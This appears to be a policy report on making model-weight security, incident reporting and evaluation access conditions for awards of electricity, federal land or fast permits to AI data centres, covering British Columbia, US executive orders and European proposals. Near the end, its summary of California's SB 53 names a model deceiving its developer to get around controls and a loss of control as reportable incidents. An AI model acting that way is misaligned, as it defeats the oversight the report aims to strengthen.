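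The Government of British Columbia's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* (2026) explains that the province's Utilities Commission Act requires BC Hydro to supply any customer that meets the necessary conditions, with the aim of equal access to electricity. BC Hydro dealt with customers in the order they joined the queue, so it couldn't turn away a data centre because a mine would create more jobs. It would have had just as little basis for turning away a data centre that wouldn't let evaluators test its customers' models.

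An earlier provincial regulation forbids BC Hydro to supply new cryptocurrency mining projects. For data centres, the province wanted slower growth rather than a ban. Bill 31, which became law on 27 November 2025, lets the government regulate the supply of electricity for data processing, including AI, and for making hydrogen for export. According to BLG's *Data centre regulation in British Columbia* (2026), a law firm summary, the government reasoned that these industries use a lot of energy but generally provide fewer jobs and less revenue than natural resource projects. Mines, sawmills and gas plants don't have to compete for electricity. TheEnergyMag's *British Columbia Opens 400MW Power Competition for AI Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the opposition B.C. Conservative Party accused the government of rationing electricity and picking "winners and losers".

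The Government of British Columbia's *Data Centre Facility and Hydrogen Production Facility Power Supply Regulation* (2026), in force since 1 February 2026, requires BC Hydro to refuse new data centre projects of 10 MW or more unless they meet the utility's minimum requirements and win a competition.

Other hosts may find the same obstacle in their own utility law. If a utility with a duty to serve announced a safety condition on its own authority, any customer that otherwise qualified could challenge it. British Columbia removed the obstacle quickly, opening the competition less than four months after the ministry invited First Nations (Indigenous peoples) and industry to information sessions on 6 October 2025. In between, the ministry met 29 First Nations, 34 local governments and 33 industry stakeholders, and it eased its plans in response. It let projects already in the queue keep their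 places, and it reduced the price premium and curtailment (temporary cuts in power use) that winners would face. A government that proposed safety conditions could expect similar pressure before any company had bid.

### What BC Hydro offered

The competition is called the 2026 Call for Demand for Emerging Industries. In its Request for Applications, BC Hydro (2026) offers up to 300 MW for AI data centres and 100 MW for storage data centres, which mainly store or process other data. Any capacity left over from the storage group goes to the AI group. These limits cover two years and fall by half, to 150 MW and 50 MW, for the year from February 2028.

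A data centre counts as an AI data centre if at least 10% of its electricity goes to AI computing and the equipment that supports it. This low threshold includes sites where AI companies are a minority of the tenants. Applicants must declare the site's purpose when they apply, even if they don't yet know who their customers will be.

Each project must ask for between 10 and 145 MW. A company can enter several sites. Two projects of the maximum size would take almost the whole AI allocation, so there may be only a few winners. On the earlier assumptions, a 145 MW site could hold about 58,000 GB300s and perform 10^26 operations in 20 days. A run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations would take about 300 days, which is probably too slow for a frontier developer. Companies that want more power can look to neighbouring Alberta, where BLG reports that the grid operator allocated 1,200 MW to two projects, one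 of them for 970 MW.

### From application to ranking

Applicants had until 9 March 2026, about five weeks after the Call opened, to submit their plans. Two of them asked for about 60 more days, but BC Hydro refused (*Questions and answers for 2026 Call for Demand*, 2026). If the Call had scored security plans, the five-week deadline would have favoured companies that already had one.

BC Hydro first checked each application against three pass/fail requirements.

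The applicant had to offer a premium of at least 10% over the standard tariff, on both its energy use and its peak demand. It also had to show it could finance the project, for example through a credit rating of at least BB-, a grade below investment grade. An affiliated company, including a foreign one, could meet this financing requirement on the applicant's behalf.

Finally, the applicant had to agree to curtail its demand on 24 hours' notice, without compensation. The minimum offer was a 10% cut for four hours at a time, at least 36 times and for at least 144 hours a year. For a 50 MW site running at full load, that is 720 megawatt-hours, or about 0.16% of its annual consumption. The data centre has to reduce its own load and can't substitute a cut somewhere else.

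Applicants that passed then paid for a feasibility study, which estimates what the grid would need to serve the site. The non-refundable fee was C$75,000, or C$10,000 for some smaller connections. BC Hydro studied each project as if it were the only one and warns that the real cost may be higher.

BC Hydro was due to deliver the studies on 11 August. Applicants then had two weeks to revise their bids, using BC Hydro's *Supplemental Application Form* (2026). They could change the premium and the amount of curtailment, but not the other promises they had made in March. A company whose site was expensive to connect could therefore try to make up for it by paying more.

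BC Hydro scores the final applications on five criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and benefits to BC Hydro | 30% | Cost of service, revenue, curtailment offered |
| Data sovereignty | 30% | Where the applicant was formed, foreign control and access, share of the site set aside for "digital sovereignty" |
| Economic benefits | 20% | Jobs, training, reuse of industrial land, help for regions in decline |
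| Environment | 10% | Efficient use of power and water, readiness to reuse heat |
| First Nations benefits | 10% | Equity, jobs, contracts, letters of support |

BC Hydro ranks AI and storage projects separately and works down each list until the capacity runs out. It breaks ties by comparing scores on cost, then on data sovereignty. BC Hydro won't shrink a project to fit the remaining capacity, so a project's chances can depend on its size as well as its score.

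Price counts for much less under these weights than in the European energy auctions described earlier. The premium is only one part of the cost criterion, which is worth 30%, and four other criteria make up the rest. Applicants know more than they did in Singapore, where the agencies published no weights, but the Request for Applications gives no formula, so they still have to guess how many points an extra 5% on the premium would earn.

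BC Hydro also keeps wide discretion. It can reject a high-scoring project that it considers a material risk, and its rules impose "no requirement to act reasonably or provide reasons". Applicants waive their right to sue over the process. As a check, BC Hydro appointed a lawyer as fairness monitor, with access to all documents and meetings.

If the applications in a group request less capacity in total than is on offer, BC Hydro can accept them all and skip the detailed evaluation. A scored safety criterion would then have no effect on who won, but an eligibility condition would still apply to every applicant.

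### Data sovereignty as a precedent

Data sovereignty generally means keeping data under the control of a country's own companies and courts. When it announced the competition, the Government of British Columbia (2026) cited a growing recognition that data centres are important for protecting Canadian data. BC Hydro scores data sovereignty mainly on who owns the applicant, who abroad could get access, and how much of the site the applicant will set aside for sovereign use. It hasn't published how many points each factor is worth.

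This is the closest precedent in the scheme for a security criterion. Ownership of a customer's data has little to do with supplying electricity, yet BC Hydro gives it as much weight as its own costs. If BC Hydro can award points for limiting foreign access to data, it could also award them for protecting data against thieves. The share of the site set aside for sovereign use is also a useful model, because the operator makes a commitment about its tenants. BC Hydro's *Applicant Declaration Form* (2026) is another, in which applicants declare that they don't intend to run the cryptocurrency projects the province has banned, on the site or through its grid connection.

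A weight of 30% could also change who wins. Of the three bidders in the earlier example, B, the middle bidder on both price and safety, would win if a safety criterion had the same weight as cost, the cost score depended only on the premium, and the bidders scored the same on everything else.

The precedent has limits because data sovereignty is popular and fits the province's economic strategy, while much of the benefit of protecting a dangerous model from theft would go to people elsewhere. Officials can also look up where a company was incorporated, but they would need specialists to judge whether it could keep out a skilled attacker. Even ownership can be hard to establish. A commentator quoted in an infonews.ca report on data centres asks whether the companies involved will be American ones "maple-washed as Canadian companies".

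Data sovereignty can also conflict with AI safety. A wholly Canadian operator may guard its servers badly, and BC Hydro might count testing by a foreign evaluator as foreign access. The criterion could steer capacity away from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the American companies that are most important for a safety condition to cover. They could still rent space from a Canadian operator, but probably not in the part of the data centre that the operator had promised for sovereign use.

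### Where a safety condition could go

The Call for Demand's requirements and weighted criteria include no AI safety conditions, such as an AI security standard, incident reporting or evaluation access. BC Hydro can reject an applicant whose criminal ties or misconduct threaten the utility's own physical or cyber security, but this protects the grid rather than the AI models in the data centre.

BC Hydro couldn't simply add AI safety as a sixth criterion next time, because the regulation allows its assessment to consider "only" a fixed list of factors, and AI safety isn't on it. One of those factors is how the applicant will safeguard data "against disclosure outside of Canada". Model weights are data, so BC Hydro could arguably give points for protecting them from foreign hackers. The phrase would be harder to apply to theft within Canada, and it doesn't obviously cover incident reporting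 or evaluation access.

The minimum requirements are more flexible. The regulation introduces them with the words "including but not limited to", which may allow BC Hydro to add a pass/fail security standard without a change in the law. An applicant that failed it could object that a utility has no authority to regulate AI models, and a court might agree. The provincial cabinet could reduce that risk by amending the regulation to mention AI security. This would probably not need a new act, because Bill 31 already lets the government make rules about supplying power for AI.

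### Bid security and the promises behind the points

Each applicant had to provide a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) as bid security, at C$25,000 per megawatt requested. That is C$1.25 million for a 50 MW project and about C$3.6 million for a 145 MW project.

An applicant loses the money if it withdraws after 1 September 2026. A winner also loses the money if it leaves the connection queue, including by refusing to follow the queue's rules, or if BC Hydro hasn't begun supplying the project by 31 December 2034. The document makes no exception for delays that are BC Hydro's fault. Unsuccessful applicants get their money back, and so does everyone if BC Hydro cancels the competition. Winners get theirs back 30 business days after their electricity supply begins.

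British Columbia's bid security is enough to discourage casual applications but small next to the cost of a data centre. The $16 billion site at Saline, Michigan, costs more than $11 million per MW, so the security would be roughly 0.2% of the cost of a comparable project. A company with a promising site could reasonably risk that much to hold a place for up to eight years.

For safety conditions, the date when BC Hydro returns the bid security matters more than the amount. BC Hydro returns it around the time the first computers switch on, before a developer has trained anything there. It therefore cannot keep the money if an operator later neglects its guards or hides a break-in.

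BC Hydro plans to enforce the promises that earned points. It expects its supply agreements and related tariff documents to include requirements "to ensure that commitments made in the Applications are in fact performed". They may also require a further deposit, called performance security. If BC Hydro includes these requirements, a promise about security could become an award term backed by money for as long as the site draws power. So far BC Hydro has only stated its intent, and the Call doesn't set the amount of the deposit, the penalties or how BC Hydro would inspect a site.

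The supply agreement matters, for example, if a winning company changes owners. An applicant must tell BC Hydro about any change in its ownership or control, but this duty ends when BC Hydro notifies the winners. Unless the supply agreement prevents it, a company could earn points as a Canadian business and its owners could then sell it to a foreign one. The Call bars applicants from transferring their rights without BC Hydro's consent, but a sale of the company's shares might not count as a transfer.

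### Projects outside the competition

The table shows how BC Hydro treats borderline projects under the scheme. It draws on BC Hydro's answers to applicants, the Request for Applications and BLG's summary.

| Project | Must it compete? |
|---|---|
| New data centre under 10 MW | No |
| One project in phases that total 10 MW or more | Yes |
| Two separate sites, one of them under 10 MW | Only the larger one |
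| Existing data centre adding less than 10 MW in total | No |
| Factory site with 50 MW, bought for use as a data centre | Yes, if the data centre will use 10 MW or more |
| Data centre sharing a building with another business | Yes, if the data centre's own share is 10 MW or more |
| Project far along in the queue by 1 February 2026 | No |
| Site that generates all its own power | No |

A site just below the 10 MW threshold could still do serious AI work. With GB300s, it could reach 10^25 operations in about a month. The rule on phases stops a company from splitting one large project into several small requests, but requests for separate small sites can still go through the ordinary process. The province also bars BC Hydro from giving extra capacity to local utilities that would resell it to a data centre.

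The exemption for advanced projects may be the largest gap. It covers projects that had signed a facilities study agreement, which starts the detailed planning of a high-voltage connection, or had paid a design deposit for a low-voltage one. BC Hydro's *2026 Call for Demand* (2026), a slide presentation for applicants, shows these projects continuing under the old process. An attendee at the presentation pointed out that the telephone companies Bell and Telus had announced projects in the province totalling well over 400 MW, more than the competition's total, and asked whether they would get separate treatment. BC Hydro declined to discuss particular projects. Blackridge Research's *TELUS Expands Sovereign AI Data Centre Network to British Columbia* reports that the first phase of Telus's three-site cluster will use 85 MW already secured from BC Hydro.

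Exempting these projects was fair to companies that had spent years planning under the old rules, and it probably spared the province some lawsuits. But it also means a safety condition in the Call would not have applied to many of the sites likely to open first.

It is less clear how the rules apply to existing storage data centres. The Call covers "any change in end use" at a site that already has power, which seems to include a storage centre that gradually fills with AI servers, but the regulation's prohibitions apply to new projects and added capacity. An operator that needs no more electricity may have no reason to tell BC Hydro what its tenants are doing.

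A company can also leave the grid and generate its own power, but BLG notes that doing so with natural gas could bring the project under Canada's Clean Electricity Regulations.

### The outcome

BC Hydro planned to tell applicants the results in mid-September 2026, according to *Emerging industries connections*, its main page on the competition. As of early December, no published list of winners could be found, so it is unclear how many companies applied, how much they offered above the 10% minimum, or whether data sovereignty changed who won.

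BC Hydro's rules allow it to name the applicants and winners, but it says it will keep individual bids private and may publish only aggregate results. Without the bids, outsiders can't work out how much revenue the province gave up for data sovereignty, which would have helped them estimate the price of a security criterion.

Winning gives a project the right to enter the connection queue or keep its place there, but it doesn't guarantee electricity, because BC Hydro still has to complete its studies and agree supply terms. It isn't yet clear whether BC Hydro will turn the applicants' promises into enforceable duties in those supply agreements. BC Hydro expects to hold another call in early 2028 and hasn't confirmed that it will use the same criteria, so the province has time to add a safety condition.

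## Offers of land and permits in the United States and Europe

Neither Singapore nor British Columbia has made AI safety a published condition for allocating data centre capacity. The closest precedent for the conditions a host might write is US Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), which President Joe Biden signed on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. It instructed two departments to lease federal land for AI data centres through a competition, with security standards and model evaluations among the lease terms. President Donald Trump revoked the order six months later.

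### The competition planned under Executive Order 14141

The Defense and Energy departments each had to look for at least three sites on their own land where a company could build a "frontier AI data center" by the end of 2027. The order defined this as a data centre that could develop, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matched or surpassed the best models of the time. Officials would have found this definition harder to apply than a threshold in megawatts or operations, but it wouldn't have gone out of date as developers learned to train good models with less compute.

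The departments were to invite bids by 31 March 2025, close the competition within 30 days and announce the winners by 30 June. According to *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025), a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, the aim was to have six sites fully permitted by the end of 2025. Winners had to pay fair market value for the land and cover the project's costs, including environmental reviews, so the main attraction was a large site with quick federal permits. Gibson Dunn noted that the order did not speed up the many non-federal permits that new transmission lines would probably need.

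Each bidder had to submit a plan for "lab-security measures" to protect the data centre and the information in it from physical, cyber and other threats. The plan had to cover who could enter and who could access materials. Another plan had to describe the frontier training planned for the site. Officials would therefore have known from the start roughly what they needed to protect, whereas applicants in British Columbia could bid without knowing who their customers would be.

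The bidder's proposed safety and security measures, and its ability to carry them out, were also among the 16 considerations the order listed for choosing the winners. Others included financing, energy and water efficiency, labour standards and the skill of the bidder's AI scientists. The order gave no weights, so the departments could have let a strong offer on financing make up for a mediocre security plan.

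### What the leases would have required

The order told the departments to include ten kinds of term in the leases. Four dealt with security and the risks of AI models.

One condition required companies to follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, and to apply them to model weights as well as buildings and equipment. The Commerce Department would identify the standards through its National Institute of Standards and Technology and AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), so the two departments that owned the land didn't need to become experts in AI security. A utility or land agency elsewhere could also rely on another body's standards.

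Another term required the owner or operator of each data centre to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department, acting through the AI Safety Institute. The memorandum was meant to support "collaborative research and evaluations" to assess the national-security and other significant risks of AI models.

The memorandum would have covered any model that a company developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site, so a developer couldn't have avoided it by training a model elsewhere and using the federal site only to serve customers. The security term was about as broad, and arguably required a company to keep protecting weights it had developed on federal land after copying them to another data centre.

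The evaluation term was weaker than it looks, because a memorandum of understanding usually records how two parties intend to cooperate and gives neither much to enforce. The order didn't specify which tests the institute could run, how much access it would have, or what would happen if it found a dangerous capability. The order also placed the duty on the data centre's owner or operator. At the site in Saline, Michigan, described earlier, a similar term would have bound Related Digital, which has no power to hand over OpenAI's models for testing.

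A third term required companies to report on the investors in the site and in the AI models running there, and to exclude anyone the departments considered a security risk. The fourth required them to take part in recurring assessments of the national-security implications of models developed on federal sites. It also required them to offer those models to the government for national-security work, on terms no worse than market rates. Officials would have been both examiners and customers, which might have given them better access but could have made them reluctant to report bad news about a model they wanted to use.

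None of the ten terms required companies to report incidents, although the security standards might have done so.

The departments also had considerable freedom to omit requirements. They had to request security plans and apply the selection criteria only to the extent that the two secretaries agreed that doing so promoted national defence, national security or the public interest. The lease terms carried a similar qualification and depended on the departments' existing legal authority. Some of this is standard drafting, because a president can't give a department powers that Congress hasn't given it. But a secretary who thought model evaluations would slow construction could probably have dropped them without violating the order.

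### Revocation

Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 with a single sentence in Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), Biden's order would have burdened projects with "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). Biden's order did set a demanding energy condition, requiring winners to buy enough new clean power to match their consumption hour by hour. The revocation also removed the order's terms on model weights and evaluations, although the White House's complaint did not concern them.

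A host that expects a change of government could therefore keep its safety conditions separate from more divisive ones, or put them in a statute. Signed leases would also have been harder to undo than the order, but the Energy Department almost certainly never signed one under it. The day after the revocation, the department named four sites for development and said that its solicitations were still to come (U.S. Department of Energy, *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025). By then it had missed the order's deadlines for inviting bids and choosing winners. It is less clear how far the Defense Department got.

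The order therefore shows that a government can draft such conditions, but a host can learn very little from it about whether companies would accept them, because the Energy Department never put them to bidders.

Trump's order offers companies more, with fewer conditions. It promises financial support, which may include loans, grants and tax incentives, to data centres that add more than 100 MW of load or have at least $500 million in committed investment. It directs the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites after consulting industry, and the Defense Department to lease suitable land competitively. It doesn't require companies to let anyone evaluate their models.

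### The Energy Department's four competitions

Between September and November 2025, the US Department of Energy invited bids for four sites with a history of nuclear work: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky.

The US Department of Energy offered up to 100,000 acres at its Idaho site but no access to its own electricity network, water rights or fibre, according to *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Its Oak Ridge offer also excluded utilities unless the parties negotiated otherwise. The department therefore has less to bargain with than BC Hydro, which sells the electricity itself. Federal land still has advantages, because the department promised quick environmental reviews and one of the two Oak Ridge areas is exempt from local zoning, so a town council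 couldn't refuse to rezone it as the township board at Saline did.

The Oak Ridge solicitation, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), retains part of what Biden's order had required.

| Subject | Executive Order 14141 | Oak Ridge solicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Security plan | Compulsory part of the bid | Compulsory part of the bid |
| Security standard | Federal standards, applied to model weights | Plan tailored to the site and based on "existing standards" |
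| Model evaluation | Memorandum with the AI Safety Institute | Not among the selection factors or general lease requirements |
| Owners and investors | Report investors and exclude security risks | Majority US ownership, disclosure of foreign connections |
| Review during the lease | Recurring assessments of AI models | Continuing reviews of the project's security |

The department may add requirements to a lease, so it could still ask the Oak Ridge winner for model evaluations. But bidders had no reason to offer them, because the selection factors did not reward doing so.

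Security had little influence on the ranking. The department listed five factors in order of importance without publishing percentages. The bidder's financial strength and what the government would receive for the land together counted for more than the other three factors combined. Experience came next, and the project description and project plan tied for last. The project plan must therefore have carried less than about 17% of the weight, because it shared less than half of the total with two factors that counted for at least as much. The security plan was one of 17 elements in the project plan. If assessors treated them all equally, security would have accounted for less than 1% of the decision.

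The security plan matters more as a requirement. The department can reject a bid without one, eliminate a bidder whose security risks it considers too serious, and end the lease if such risks emerge later and the company can't reduce them. In effect, it uses security as both an eligibility condition and an award term. The weakness is that the department plans to settle the final security plan with the winner after selection, when the winner no longer has to compete with rivals.

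In other respects the department keeps more control than BC Hydro. A leaseholder must report changes in foreign ownership within 15 business days throughout the lease, not just until the award. Bidders at Oak Ridge also had to explain who would use the data centre and for how long, and a winner needs the department's written approval for any sublease. If an AI developer wanted to rent a whole building from the leaseholder, the department could make its approval depend on a safety condition. A developer that only bought computing time would probably not need a sublease, so the department could not impose a condition this way.

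The other three competitions are less well documented in public sources. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE seeks proposals for AI data centers at Paducah* lists three criteria for that site: technological readiness, financial viability and plans for obtaining permits. World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River* gives the same three for Oak Ridge, but the full solicitation there also required a security plan. The short Paducah list therefore doesn't show whether security was a requirement at that site. At Idaho, officials stressed speed and realistic financing, according to Hogan Lovells.

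### Who won, and what they will build

The US Department of Energy hoped to choose its Idaho partners by 19 December 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). It made its selections for Savannah River and Paducah in July 2026.

At Savannah River, the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data centre with about 2 GW of its own generation. In *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026), the agency stresses that the selection isn't a final award and that any agreement depends on "safety and security evaluations", among other approvals. These evaluations probably concern the site, which has a nuclear weapons mission, and not the AI models that customers would run there.

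At Paducah, Brookfield will develop and operate a 1.8 GW campus, and NextEra Energy will build gas-fired generation and batteries to supply it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts private investment at more than $100 billion and expects construction to finish in 2031. Brookfield says the parties still have to negotiate and sign the final documents. The official announcements for the two sites emphasise electricity prices and, at Paducah, jobs, but neither mentions protecting model weights or testing models.

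Amentum, Brookfield and NextEra do not develop frontier AI models, so a safety condition in their leases would have the same limited reach as one on Singapore's August awards. Biden's order might have produced different winners, since it required the departments to consider a bidder's AI scientists and its plans for high-quality training. But it allowed partners to do the training, so an infrastructure company could have won by teaming up with an AI laboratory. The Oak Ridge factors give most weight to money, which favours companies that can finance and build on a huge scale, with or without AI expertise.

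These sites are much larger than anything on offer in Singapore or British Columbia. On the earlier assumptions, a 1 GW data centre could hold about 400,000 GB300s and complete a training run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations in about six weeks. If a condition reached the developers using these sites, it would therefore cover some of the largest training runs now expected. But it would have to apply beyond the four solicitations to cover the largest project, a 10 GW data centre on another former uranium site at Portsmouth, Ohio. The department announced a partnership for that project in March 2026 (Newsday, 2026).

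The department might struggle to use cheaper land as an incentive for better security. Its loan office can finance up to 80% of an eligible energy project's costs, but a project that rents federal land below market value may have trouble getting such a loan, according to the Oak Ridge solicitation. A winner that accepted strict security terms in return for low rent could lose access to financing worth far more than the rent reduction. The department could avoid this by charging market rent and making the security terms a condition of the loan, if the law governing its loans allows it.

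### Faster permits in exchange for security

A government can also offer faster permits. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed "special compute zones" where companies would get them in return for stronger security. The Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones* describes a European version in more detail.

In Europe, a data centre often waits more than 48 months for permits and environmental approvals. The Centre would cut this to 180 days in zones that governments had assessed in advance, such as the sites of old coal power stations. These sites may already have grid connections of 500 to 1,000 MW. A company would deal with one office and could build if it met a published checklist. Each zone would start with at least 200 MW of electrical capacity.

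The security requirements would depend on how a company used the data centre. Ordinary commercial AI would need standard cybersecurity. A company training large foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build products) would need a higher tier, including measures such as penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. The top tier, for uses critical to national and European security, would add hardware protections and staff vetting by intelligence agencies. The European Commission would keep a list of uses that require the higher tiers and update it with the EU's cybersecurity agency and member states.

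This is regulation with a reward for complying. Companies would have a strong reason to meet the security standard, but they wouldn't compete for a place by offering more security. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a 200 MW site full of H100s would bring in about $3 billion a year before costs, so opening even a few months early could pay for a good deal of security. The guaranteed 200 MW matters as much as the deadline, because the reward is worth less if the grid connection takes longer than the permits or if the company can use its chips somewhere else in the meantime.

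The Centre proposes that construction could begin if regulators hadn't responded or objected within 180 days. This is reasonable for noise limits, but a short-staffed security agency could end up approving a site for frontier training by failing to reply. The government could prevent this by letting construction start on time but withholding permission to train large models until the security review is complete. An operator might also build to the cheapest tier and later rent its computers to a company training a large model, so the conditions would need to require it to report the change and upgrade first.

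The proposal would make data centres publish their water use, hourly carbon emissions and plans for waste heat, but it is narrower than Biden's order in that it includes no AI incident reporting or evaluation access.

The Centre wrote its proposal in response to the planned Cloud and AI Development Act. In 2025, the Commission said the initiative aimed to triple EU data centre capacity within five to seven years, make the new sites sustainable, and ensure that critical AI applications could run on highly secure, EU-based cloud services. The last aim resembles British Columbia's interest in data sovereignty. Achieving it would give Europeans a safer place to run sensitive applications, but wouldn't by itself require developers to protect their model weights or let anyone test them.

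The Centre recommends an EU regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states, over a directive, which each state would write into its own law. A regulation would also prevent companies from choosing the member state with the weakest version of a safety condition. Smaller states could host only the basic tier, which would create no loophole as long as a data centre's use determined the security it needed.

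The EU also plans to help pay for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models, and could attach safety conditions to the funding. A developer with enough money of its own could avoid those conditions by building a data centre without the subsidy.

### Halting construction until safeguards exist

In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting new data centres in the United States until Congress enacts AI safeguards. Every company would have to wait, whatever safety terms it was willing to accept.

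The main argument for a national halt is that it would be hard to avoid within the country. A developer that dislikes the terms of one competition can rent an existing building, buy private land or try another state. A halt would rule out the last two options. It would also give the industry's lobbyists a reason to help pass a law, because every month without one would cost the industry money. At present, companies can keep building while lawmakers argue, so delay costs them little.

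A halt to data centre construction would leave existing sites running, and a 50 MW site is enough to train a model near the frontier. The halt would limit how many experiments developers could run and how many customers they could serve, which might slow them down, but it wouldn't make their current models safer. It would also favour companies that have plenty of capacity over newcomers. Some construction would move abroad, where US officials would find it harder to inspect. Depending on how Congress defined a data centre, the halt could also hold up projects that have little to do with AI.

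If the trigger were worded so that any AI law could end the halt, Congress might pass a weak one to restart construction. If the law had to meet a long list of demands, the halt could last for years.

Congress might find it easier to halt construction than to pass the safeguards directly, because a halt could also win votes from people who worry about electricity bills, water or noise and have no strong views on AI models. But those supporters might settle for cheaper electricity without the safeguards. For now the proposal also faces a president whose stated priority is to build data centres faster.

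## Security, incident reporting and evaluation terms

A host that attaches safety conditions to an award of power, land or quicker permits has to specify who must do what and how to check compliance. A data centre operator can guard its building and report what happens there, but it can't let anyone test a model that belongs to someone else.

### Security levels for model weights

Discussions of how well a company should guard its model weights usually use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report published by the American research organisation RAND. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack the weights and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

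| Level | Attacker | Resources assumed for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers, routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
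| SL5 | The most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The report recommends measures for each level but calls them preliminary. They also become outdated, because AI now does part of a hacker's work and $1 million buys more hacking than it did in 2024. A contract that copied the 2024 measures for SL3 might therefore fail to stop some of the attackers the host meant to keep out. A safer contract would name the level and let a security agency update the measures.

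Members of the RAND team have since used the scale in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), criticising Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to plan for insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is close to SL3, though it doesn't use RAND's numbers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the top level into a standard for AI data centres.

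RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar five-step scale to methods for improving models. This knowledge is harder to protect than model weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can reveal some of it in a short conversation. A host can do little to prevent such disclosures, since most of those employees work elsewhere.

For a 50 MW award, SL3 is a more reasonable minimum than SL5. It protects against criminals and dishonest employees, and the host could give points for a credible plan to reach SL4. An SL5 minimum would leave the host with no qualified bidders because, according to IFP, no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a determined operation by a highly capable state.

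### What the building can and cannot protect

The operator controls the fence, guards, cameras and locked cages. It can inspect equipment on arrival, destroy old drives on site, and vet its own staff and the contractors who service the cooling. It can also keep the building's control systems on a separate network, so that someone who breaks into the cooling software can't reach the customers' servers. If the developer wants a room shielded against electronic eavesdropping, or one with no outside network connection, the operator has to plan for it before construction.

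Most of the rest is up to the developer, or to a cloud company that runs the servers for it. The developer decides which employees can read the weights, whether the servers keep them encrypted, and how much data can leave the system in an hour. It has to secure its software, which IFP says can run to billions of lines of code at a leading laboratory. It also decides where else to keep copies of the weights, which could be stolen however well the data centre is guarded. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says researchers sometimes still have weights on their own laptops, but expects companies to keep them only inside data centres eventually.

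A host therefore needs two security terms, one for the operator and one for the developer. A single promise to "meet SL3" would let each company assume the other was responsible for the difficult parts.

An independent assessor can check the operator's part fairly easily by visiting the site, reading staff records and trying to get in. Common certificates such as ISO 27001 help, but they mainly show that a company manages its security systematically, and a certified company may still be unable to stop a criminal syndicate. The developer's part takes longer to check and needs rarer skills. For the highest levels, IFP wants American intelligence and military agencies to run realistic quarterly attacks on important AI systems, using methods that commercial testers can't replicate, but few hosts could arrange this.

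Few cost estimates exist for levels below SL5. IFP puts a programme of full-scale SL5 data centres at tens of billions of dollars, presumably including much that any large data centre would need anyway. As a rough calculation for SL3, ten posts staffed around the clock would need about 50 guards, at five per post, and cost $5 million a year at an assumed $100,000 per guard. A 50 MW site full of H100s, rented at the earlier figure of $3 per chip-hour, would bring in about $750 million a year. The guards would cost less than 1% of that, although the developer's software work could cost far more.

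Delay could be more expensive than guards. The same site loses about $2 million in rent for every day it stands idle, so a security review that held up the opening by a month would lose the companies some $60 million. The host can avoid most of this loss by approving the building's design before construction and inspecting each hall as the operator finishes it.

### What the reporting laws require

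An incident-reporting term needs to define what counts as an incident, who reports it, how soon, and to whom. Three sets of rules already define these for developers, though New York's rules don't take effect until 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Large developers, with the same compute threshold |
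| To whom | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Is theft of weights enough? | Yes, under the code | Only if it results in death or injury | Only if it results in death or injury |

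The EU Act only requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

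The incident reporting rules in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, cover four kinds of event: theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York amended its act in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely, but kept its shorter reporting deadline.

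Under these definitions, California's law wouldn't require a report if a spy copied a model's weights but nobody had yet been harmed, although a warning would be most useful then. The threshold of 10^26 operations also excludes most of the Claude models released in 2026, judging by what Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December about their training compute. A host could close both gaps by requiring reports of any suspected theft, whatever the consequences, and by using the lower threshold of 10^25.

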